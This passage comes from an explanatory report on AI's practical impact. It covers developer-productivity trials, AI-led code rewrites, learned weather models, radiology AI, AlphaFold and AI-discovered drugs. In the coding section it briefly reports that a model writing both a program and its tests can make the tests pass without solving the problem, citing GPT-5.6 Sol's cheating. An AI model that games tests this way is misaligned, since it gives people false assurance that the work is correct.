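The 95% range for the extra time developers took with AI was 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the trial ruled out anything like the speed-up experts expected. It also casts doubt on surveys in which programmers report how much time AI saves them, because these developers still believed AI had made them faster after it had slowed them down.

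The slowdown is compatible with the progress in time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of an hour, measured against people new to the code. The developers in the trial knew their projects thoroughly, and those projects had high standards for style, testing and documentation that an automatic score would miss. A novice on an unfamiliar project might well have gained from the same tools.

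METR began a second trial in August 2025, with some of the same developers and many new ones. In February 2026 it estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new recruits was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero effect. But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger. It therefore decided to change the design of the trial.

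According to Newsroom America, a METR study of Anthropic published in November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. Anthropic's models had improved greatly since the first trial, and its staff may also use them better than most programmers do. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic had METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence.

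### Rewrites and other uses

By 2026, engineers were using AI for jobs that firms had long avoided as too expensive. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team behind him. He put the AI bill at about $120,000, or some 15 cents a line, and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

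Both success stories come largely from the people responsible for them, and Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude. They are still strong evidence of what AI can do, because a rewrite that didn't work would be hard to hide from users. No engineer can carefully read almost 50,000 new lines a day, so confidence in the result has to come mainly from tests. Rewrites suit AI because the old program shows what the new one should do in every case anyone thinks to test.

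Migrating other old systems is the most obvious next use. Banks and governments still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that few programmers know well. AI can translate the code and compare the old and new versions on past transactions. Finding out which oddities of the old system people rely on and persuading a bank to switch will take longer. Widespread migration could therefore come well after it becomes technically possible.

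An AI system can prove that a security flaw exists by producing an attack that works. A fix is harder to confirm because it has to block every variant of the attack without breaking anything else. Even a correct fix protects nobody until users install it. If the same model writes a program and its tests, it can make the tests pass without solving the problem, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating illustrates. Firms will probably want separate models, or people, to decide what the tests should cover.

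Routine maintenance, such as updating a program when its components change, should become largely automatic before work that depends on knowing a project's history. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes 5.6 doublings in task length. If the trend holds, AI would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028 if task length doubles every 3.6 months, or in early 2030 if it doubles every seven months. Those dates apply to tasks with a checkable result and a 50% chance of success, which is too unreliable for a firm to leave a year's work unattended.

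LEAP's experts expect openings for beginners to remain scarce. People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2019 and 2023, and about 7% when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel in late 2025. The median forecast for 2040 was 7.8% among experts and 10% among superforecasters. Some panellists blamed AI for the low hiring, while others pointed to the wider economy.

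## Weather forecasting

AI weather models only forecast the weather, unlike the general models that now write proofs and programs. In early 2021, specialists thought neural networks would need fundamental breakthroughs to replace the physics-based models that weather services run on supercomputers. Four years later, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 countries, made a neural network part of its official service.

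### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based forecast starts with an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations send millions of measurements a day, but most of the atmosphere remains unmeasured. A procedure called data assimilation fills the gaps by adjusting the latest short-range forecast to fit the new measurements, allowing for errors in both. Meteorologists call the result the analysis.

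A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. It advances the weather a little at a time until the forecast reaches ten days or more. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a box, so empirical formulas stand in for them. By 2021 this method could predict a hurricane's track to within 150 km up to four days ahead, according to Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*

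A learned model starts from the same analysis but forecasts without the equations. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes Google DeepMind's model of that name, which takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one, six hours later. Each state consists of 227 values at about a million points around the globe. The model then uses its prediction as the newest state and repeats the step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

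GraphCast learned to do this from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a modern physics model. DeepMind trained it on data from 1979 to 2017, adjusting its 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and ERA5. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips. The trained model could produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip, compared with about an hour for ECMWF's physics model on a supercomputer.

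### What specialists expected

In February 2021, Schultz and colleagues at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany wrote that research on forecasting with neural networks was "still in its infancy". They thought it "not inconceivable" that physics-based models would one day become obsolete, but only after "a number of fundamental breakthroughs". They concluded that the question of whether neural networks would replace most or all of the current systems "cannot be answered at this point."

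The paper gave no date, so nobody can score it as a forecast of timing. It also asked whether neural networks could take over the whole process, from raw observations to the finished forecast. That was a harder question than the one GraphCast answered, because GraphCast replaced only the middle of the process.

They were wrong about what neural networks would replace first. They thought the networks would be better suited to replacing the whole forecasting chain than the physics model alone, and that this would probably take several networks, each producing a few kinds of forecast. But a single network that replaced only the physics model beat ECMWF's best single forecast. They also expected success to depend on building physical laws into the networks, but GraphCast was trained only to reduce squared error. Physical limits did help later. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast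 model AIFS* (2025) reports that adding some to ECMWF's own model substantially improved its rain forecasts.

Their practical advice was better. They complained that the field lacked shared benchmarks, except for a new one called WeatherBench, which Lam and colleagues later credited with helping the field advance.

Learned global models existed in 2021, but they were crude. *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* (Durran, 2021) presented one that predicted six variables on a grid more than five times coarser than GraphCast's.

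### The results of 2023 and 2024

The Chinese company Huawei published its AI forecasting model, Pangu-Weather, in *Nature* in July 2023. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) found the model more accurate than the best physics-based system on every variable tested. *Science* published GraphCast, another AI forecasting model, the same year.

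Both models produce a single forecast. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so weather services also run an ensemble of dozens of forecasts with slight variations to see how likely each outcome is. DeepMind's GenCast also produces an ensemble. It turns random noise into a plausible next state of the atmosphere, so every run differs. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2024) reports that the model can produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes.

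| Model | ECMWF forecast used for comparison | Where the learned model was more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Single forecast | All tested variables |
| GraphCast | Single forecast | 90.3% of 1,380 targets |
| GenCast | Ensemble | 97.4% of 1,320 targets |

GenCast's figure comes from the preprint. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, gives 97.2% for the *Nature* version.

A target is one variable at one height and one lead time, such as the temperature 5 km up, three days ahead. GraphCast's 1,380 targets are far from independent, because a model that predicts Wednesday's winds well will usually predict Thursday's well too. The percentages also count narrow wins the same as large ones. On the standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, GraphCast's errors were about 7 to 14% smaller than the physics model's.

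Most of GraphCast's losses were in the stratosphere, far above the weather people experience. With the two highest levels excluded, it was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. The targets did not include rain, because ERA5's rain data have known biases.

Each developer tested its own model, which is a reason for caution, but the weather services then ran their own tests and mostly reached the same conclusions.

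### Official use

ECMWF calls its learned model the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). When it entered service, ECMWF (2025) reported that it beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. Andrew Charlton-Perez, quoted in the University of Reading's *ECMWF AI forecasts become operational* (2025), called it "a huge milestone" because it was the first such model in operation at a major centre.

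The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the US National Weather Service, adapted GraphCast rather than building a model from scratch. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) gives the launch date as 17 December, ten months after ECMWF's launch.

| Date | Service | Learned models entering service |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | ECMWF | AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time |
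| 1 July 2025 | ECMWF | AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts |
| 17 December 2025 | United States | AIGFS (single forecast), AIGEFS (ensemble) and HGEFS (hybrid ensemble) |
| 12 May 2026 | ECMWF | Version 2 of both AIFS models |
| 27 July 2026 | United States | Version 1.1 of AIGFS |

The American hybrid pools 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics-based ones. In early tests it consistently beat either set alone on most major measures, according to Ocean News' *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. The learned set was only about as good as the physics-based set, so the gain probably comes largely from combining forecasts with different errors.

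Learned and physics-based models still run side by side in 2026. ECMWF's May upgrade improved both and added the first learned forecasts of waves and snow cover, which ECMWF (2026) found more accurate than the physics model's. At the same time, ECMWF stopped running other developers' learned models in real time.

### Why adoption was quick

About 26 months passed between the GraphCast preprint and ECMWF's launch. Developers could all use the same decades of free training data from ERA5. DeepMind also released GraphCast's trained weights, the numbers the model uses to compute a forecast, for free, so NOAA only had to train them further on its own recent analyses.

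Forecasters can also check every forecast against the actual weather within days. A service that issues four forecasts a day can compare a new model with the old one on more than a hundred cases in a month, whereas a hospital or a carmaker may wait years for enough rare failures to judge a system. Developers can also test a model without waiting for new weather, by using past years that they kept out of its training. DeepMind compared GraphCast with the physics model on about 730 start times from 2018. One chip can make that many forecasts in about 12 hours, at under a minute each.

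Meteorologists had agreed on how to score forecasts long before AI arrived. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes a shared archive that has let researchers compare ensemble forecasts from the world's weather centres for two decades. In June 2026 the US National Weather Service put its learned models' scores on public websites (*Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*, 2026).

Frequent scoring helps less with rare events. Forecasts several weeks ahead depend partly on sudden warmings of the stratosphere, which happen only a few times a year. ECMWF had to hold back five years of data to test a model for that range.

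The decision to adopt the models was also simple, because the same organisation tests and uses them. ECMWF could put the AIFS into service without persuading thousands of customers, and its member countries then received the output along with the forecasts they already used.

Learned models need so little energy and computing that neither service had to give anything up to run one. The AIFS uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physics model. AIGFS makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing resources its physics-based counterpart needs. A service can therefore add a learned model and let forecasters ignore it when they distrust it, which is a much easier decision than replacing a trusted system.

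### Record-breaking weather

Learned models have most trouble with weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Lee reports that in a study published in *Science Advances* in May 2026, ECMWF's physics model consistently beat the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics model has an advantage there because its equations apply even to temperatures nobody has measured before.

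This is consistent with DeepMind's finding that GraphCast improves forecasts of cyclone tracks and extreme heat. Most severe weather resembles something in the 39 years of training data, but record-breaking weather, by definition, exceeds anything in it. In 2021, Schultz and colleagues had warned that examples of extreme weather are scarce, noting that any given place in Germany has fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain in a decade.

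The study tested early AI models, so newer ones may do better. But climate change will keep producing days of heat outside the historical range, when a wrong forecast does the most harm.

### Fine detail

The AIFS has grid boxes about 30 km wide, large enough to contain a whole thunderstorm, while those in ECMWF's physics model are 9 km wide. ECMWF (2025) says that its physics-based ensemble "remains indispensable for high-resolution fields". CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026) reports that the American service launched a new physics-based model for storm-scale forecasts over North America in November 2026.

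Training on squared error rewards blurred forecasts, so a finer grid would not be enough. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the other will be calm. A forecast of 40 for one town and 0 for the other is right half the time and wrong by 40 in both towns the other half, so its squared errors add up to 1,600 on average. A forecast of 20 for both towns is always wrong by 20 in each, so its squared errors add up to 800. The model therefore scores better by predicting two weak storms, even though only one strong storm can occur.

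GraphCast still won on 88% of the targets when DeepMind blurred the physics model's forecasts to give them the same advantage, so blurring did not create GraphCast's lead. But blurring matters to anyone who needs to know how strong a storm will be. The first version of AIGFS predicted cyclones' tracks better than the physics model but their intensity worse. Version 1.1 replaces the point-by-point squared error with a measure that compares patterns of different sizes across the globe. This improves intensity forecasts and reduces blurring, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026). NOAA's *Change Log* credits the same fix to the first version, which conflicts with what NOAA reported at the launch.

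### Dependence on physics-based data

Learned models in official use still need the physics model to help produce both their training data and the analysis from which each forecast starts. If a weather service switched off its physics model, it would soon lack the analysis needed to run the learned one. The savings in energy and computing therefore apply only to the forecast step.

The learned models' dependence on starting data from the physics model has already caused faults. After ECMWF updated its physics model, the soil moisture in the starting data changed, and the AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a problem ECMWF (2026) named "rain pox". Before the May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF found that its learned ensemble did worse when started from the new physics model's data, so it had to retrain the ensemble and replace both the ensemble and the physics model on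 the same day.

A prototype described in ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) may remove this dependence. It learns from observations alone, with no analysis or reconstructed weather, and forecasts from the latest 30 hours of measurements, which it reads in six-hour blocks. Since it does not wait for data assimilation, it can finish a forecast within minutes of the latest measurements arriving, and ECMWF sees no basic obstacle to hourly or half-hourly updates. The prototype runs every day but uses only some of the available observations. It is much closer than GraphCast to what Schultz and colleagues had in mind, less than six years after they wrote that several breakthroughs were needed.

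### What agencies plan

ECMWF describes its learned and physics-based systems as complementary and is studying ways to combine them. It is also extending the range of learned forecasts, and on 4 December 2026 it announced experimental ones up to six weeks ahead. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026), these match the skill of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth.

American plans are less settled. *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026) describes physics-based prediction as "at a crossroads" after decades when most progress came from improving the physics models. NOAA also wants to move computing to the cloud, but Robles (2026) reports in *NOAA wants better forecasts* that the agency is still working out how.

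If forecasting from observations keeps improving, learned models could produce most routine global forecasts by the mid-2030s. Physics models would probably stay in use longer to handle unprecedented extremes and to supply training data for a changing climate. Forecasts of particular days will improve less at long range, because the atmosphere loses most of the information in its starting state after about two weeks. Beyond that, even a much better model can mostly predict only whether a week is likely to be warmer or wetter than usual.

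## Medicine: reading scans, protein structures and new drugs

It can take two years to learn that a screening programme missed a cancer, and most of a decade to learn whether a new drug works, whereas a weather service can check a forecast within days. Some forecasts about AI in medicine have been too pessimistic, and others far too optimistic. AI predicted the shapes of proteins decades before many biologists expected, but it did not soon make radiologists unnecessary, as the best-known forecast about AI in hospitals said it would.

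### Hinton's advice

Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he himself found the argument compelling.

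Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the task of diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was about neural networks, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how hospitals work, and Hinton was not an expert on either.

The profession has grown since then. The number of radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Much of that growth only kept pace with the population. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 Americans in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022. Demand for scans grew faster than the number of radiologists, and the resulting shortage pushed average pay to $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before.

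Following the advice to stop training radiologists would have made the shortage much worse. American hospitals offered 1,090 training posts in radiology in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025. Stopping for five years would have deprived the country of more than 5,000 radiologists, about one in seven of those now working.

### What the cleared devices can do

AI matched radiologists at some individual tasks early on. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. That was a year after Hinton spoke. But most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans.

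Even so, the number of products has grown quickly. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). More than three-quarters of such devices are for radiology. Most reached the market by a route that requires the maker to show that the device is similar to an existing one.

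FDA clearance is therefore weak evidence that a device helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for every device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. Three had studies of outcomes such as deaths, illness or returns to hospital. Clearance also doesn't mean that doctors use the device. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI in their practice.

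### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, according to Lund University, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

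*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers, the study's main outcome. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
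| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI was not much worse, meaning no more than 20% extra interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% range from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly met that limit. Because the range includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The title of ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) therefore overstates the result. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 in the control group, but Gommers and colleagues reported those counts only descriptively.

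The clearest gain was in time saved. ICT&health also reports earlier results from the same trial, in which AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% while screening found 29% more cancers.

The extra cancers are harder to interpret. The rates in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be tumours that would never have harmed the woman, and two years is too short to tell the difference.

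AI may soon read some mammograms without a radiologist. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European clearance for AI that closes breast-screening cases by itself, according to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026). The system reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal and sends all others to at least one radiologist. Vara says about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the system could save radiologists a lot of work. The clearance does not cover women with symptoms, and Vara's best-known study tested a different way of using the system.

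Vara's clearance came ten years after Hinton's speech, at the end of his longer deadline, and covers only the easiest cases in one type of scan. Some hospital leaders think AI could already do much more. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." The article disputes his claim, and neither MASAI nor Vara's clearance supports it beyond screening.

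### Why matching a doctor was not enough

Hospitals have reason to be careful, given their experience with an earlier generation of software. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after trials in which radiologists did better with it. Medicare began paying radiologists $7 extra per mammogram to use it, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

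The radiologists' behaviour was part of the problem. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that a film showed no cancer, an effect that a test of the software alone would not have revealed.

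Modern models can also lose as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy on scans from a hospital outside the training data. Scanners differ, and developers tend to leave blurred or ambiguous images out of their training sets. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Among the models whose developers reported their test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital. A careful hospital therefore has to test each model on its own patients. A developer who retrains a model to fix a fault needs a new approval.

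Legal liability and payment rules favour keeping a doctor involved. Missed and mistaken diagnoses account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and one faulty program could harm many patients before anyone noticed. Many malpractice insurers now cover only scans that a licensed doctor has reviewed. Medicare and Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a doctor makes the final reading, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. An American hospital that let AI read scans alone would save on salaries but lose those payments and its insurance cover.

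Makers can solve the insurance problem if they trust their product enough. IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without needing a doctor, and the firm behind it promises to compensate clinics for the product's errors. In return, clinics must follow strict conditions on which patients and images they use it for.

Besides reading scans, radiologists supervise examinations, advise other doctors and train their successors, and some carry out procedures. Sources disagree about how much of the job these other tasks make up. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which reading images took 36% of radiologists' time. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) puts performing and interpreting imaging studies together at 67%. If AI did all the work counted in these figures perfectly, radiologists would keep 64% of their present work by the first figure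 and 33% by the second. Many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read, so even the higher figure is probably too low for them.

### More scans for each radiologist

Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, estimated how much time AI could save on each of a radiologist's tasks. His model predicts that radiologists' hours will fall by 33% within five years, with a range of 14 to 49%. Most of the saving comes from using AI to draft reports and to clear normal X-rays and mammograms. Several of the inputs are his own judgement, because nobody has measured the effect.

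Langlotz expects growth in imaging to more than offset the saving, so that few radiologists lose their jobs. But if each scan takes a third less time, the number of scans must rise by about half to keep radiologists' total hours the same, which over five years means growth of 8% a year. CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, growing about 7% a year, and at that pace total hours would fall slightly. However, Langlotz thinks his estimate of the time saved is at the upper end of what is likely, because hospitals will not adopt every tool. Some of the time saved would also go to work that is now understaffed, as the United States had 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026.

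Making scans cheaper and faster also increases demand for them. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and at Vancouver General Hospital each radiologist was reading 98% more CT scans within a year. According to Mousa, no radiologist lost a job because of the change. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in his forecast and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. Five years was too short even for image analysis alone. Gans and his co-authors made a better forecast in their book *Prediction Machines*, which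 listed five roles in medical imaging that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overruling the machine.

### Protein structures

Structural biologists made the opposite mistake. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years, but reading the order of the amino acids is quick and cheap, so biologists had hoped since the 1970s to compute the shape from that order.

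A contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has measured progress in predicting protein shapes every two years since 1994. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have just worked out but not yet published, so the competing teams cannot tune their methods to the answers. The teams submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental ones.

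The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the width of an atom. If the four percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. The organisers consider a prediction that scores about 90 comparable to a structure found by experiment.

The best team's median score on the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to use as a template, stayed at about 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. Google DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold system in 2018 and scored almost 60. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall.

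AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape partly by comparing its sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. A neural network turns many such clues into a shape, then takes that shape as input and refines it. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive over five decades. As in weather forecasting, free data and an agreed test already existed when the AI was developed.

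Venki Ramakrishnan, a structural biologist with a Nobel Prize, said the result had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted." As with Go, nobody seems to have surveyed the field beforehand, so his remark is an informed recollection rather than a forecast that can be scored. Extending the recent trend would have been much more accurate than the opinion he describes. The best score on the hardest proteins rose by nearly 20 points between 2016 and 2018. Further rises of that size every two years would have taken it to almost 80 in 2020 and past 90 in 2022, so the forecast would have been about two years late. Before 2018, though, the same method would have predicted almost no progress.

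AlphaFold did not put experimenters out of work either. DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) describes how the wait for a structure fell from months to minutes. It also cites a 2025 study in which researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than comparable colleagues. Productive laboratories may have been quicker to adopt AlphaFold, so it may not have caused the whole difference.

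### Why a better prediction does not shorten a trial

A protein's shape helps a chemist design a molecule that attaches to it, but does not show whether blocking that protein will slow a disease or what else the molecule will do in the body. Companies find that out by testing the drug in people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in patients and for the right dose. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in a much larger group.

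Much of the time needed to develop a drug goes on recruiting patients and waiting for results. If patients with a lung disease usually get worse over a year, a trial needs about a year per patient to show that a drug slows the decline, no matter how quickly a computer designed the drug. OpenAI puts median clinical development at 8.3 years and the whole path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. Trials have become longer, from an average of 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018. The FDA's review time has fallen from about 27 months to 10 since 1992, so regulators are not the main cause.

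AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. Only 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach approval, so a company needs about 13 candidates for each success. If AI doubled that rate, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, but each would still take about eight years. AI can also find suitable patients and spot failing trials early. According to one analysis that OpenAI cites, such tools could shorten the clinical stage by more than 20%.

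Trials can sometimes be fast. Covid-19 vaccines went from design to emergency approval in under a year, because governments paid for the stages to overlap and infections were common enough to show within months whether the vaccines worked. In early 2025, doctors developed a gene-editing treatment for a single infant in six months. Neither approach would suit a pill that millions of people might take for a slowly worsening disease.

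### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a fatal scarring of the lungs), is the most advanced test of AI in drug discovery. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein to block and to design the molecule that blocks it. The company had a candidate after 18 months and began Phase 1 trials within 30 months.

In the Phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The researchers mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. They also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres, while the 17 on placebo lost 20.

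That is encouraging, since the disease normally only gets worse, but the groups were tiny. The published ranges for the two groups imply a 95% range for the 119-millilitre difference of slightly below zero to about 250, so chance could still explain it. A 12-week trial is also too short to show whether patients live longer.

Insilico announced on 9 September 2026 that it had treated the first patient in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030. The first volunteers took the drug in late 2021, so clinical development would last eight or nine years, which is about normal, and all the time AI saved came before the trials.

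Other candidates are at earlier stages. By late 2023, companies that build their research around AI, with their partners, had brought 75 molecules into trials. At the usual success rate, about six would reach approval, mostly around 2030 or later. None had completed Phase 3 by mid-2025, but few had had time to, so this is weak evidence of their quality.

### When AI-discovered drugs could arrive

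A drug project that begins in 2026 and takes the usual time would reach approval between 2038 and 2041. The other rows below show the timeline if AI makes the early research as fast as it was for rentosertib, and then if it also shortens the clinical stage by a fifth.

| Assumption | Years to approval | Approval date |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 12 to 15 | 2038–2041 |
| Early research in 2.5 years, usual trials | 10.8 | About 2037 |
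| Early research in 2.5 years, trials 20% shorter | 9.1 | About 2035 |

The median expert surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected AI-discovered drugs to make up about 25% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2040. A quarter of the experts expected less than 10%, and another quarter expected more than half.

At the usual pace, a drug approved between 2038 and 2040 comes from a project that began between 2023 and 2028, so this is a forecast about research happening now. Even a dramatic improvement in AI in the 2030s would arrive too late to affect most of those drugs, unless it also shortened trials.

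Part of the disagreement may be about which drugs count. The question covers drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. Rentosertib was already in trials by then, so a strict reading would exclude it, while a loose reading might include almost any new drug, since few chemists will work without AI for long. A few best-selling drugs also bring in much of the industry's revenue, so one or two successes could change the share a lot. The 25% is a reasonable middle guess, but 10% or 60% would not be surprising.

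### Clinics in the 2040s

The safest prediction is that AI will sort screening mammograms, because a large randomised trial supports this use and it saves the time of doctors who are in short supply. By the 2040s, AI will probably clear most normal mammograms on its own in countries that now pay two radiologists to read each one. Plain X-rays are likely to follow. Langlotz cites studies in which AI could safely clear up to 40% of those from outpatients. In the United States, this depends on Medicare changing its payment rule, which could happen in any year or not for decades.

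General models that can read any scan and write the whole report would change more, because they would remove the need for a separate model for each condition, one of the main obstacles Mousa describes. But it is less certain when they will reach clinics. In August 2026 the FDA was still asking for comments on how to regulate devices based on generative AI.

Radiologists will almost certainly still be working in twenty years. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) projects that the number of US radiologists will grow from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 by 2055 if training posts stay level, or 52,591 if posts increase. The average career lasts about 35 years, so many of the radiologists of the 2040s are already practising or in training. The supply forecast is therefore fairly firm, but it is based on training posts and departures and doesn't estimate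 how many radiologists hospitals will want. A companion study, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage*, projects that the use of imaging will rise by only 17 to 27% by 2055 if people keep having scans at current rates. If that is right and AI saves a third of the work, there could be too many radiologists. But scanning has recently grown so much faster than this that a surplus looks unlikely before the late 2030s.

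Dozens of AI-discovered drugs are already in trials, so at an ordinary success rate several should be on the market by the early 2040s. No one knows whether they will be better than other drugs.

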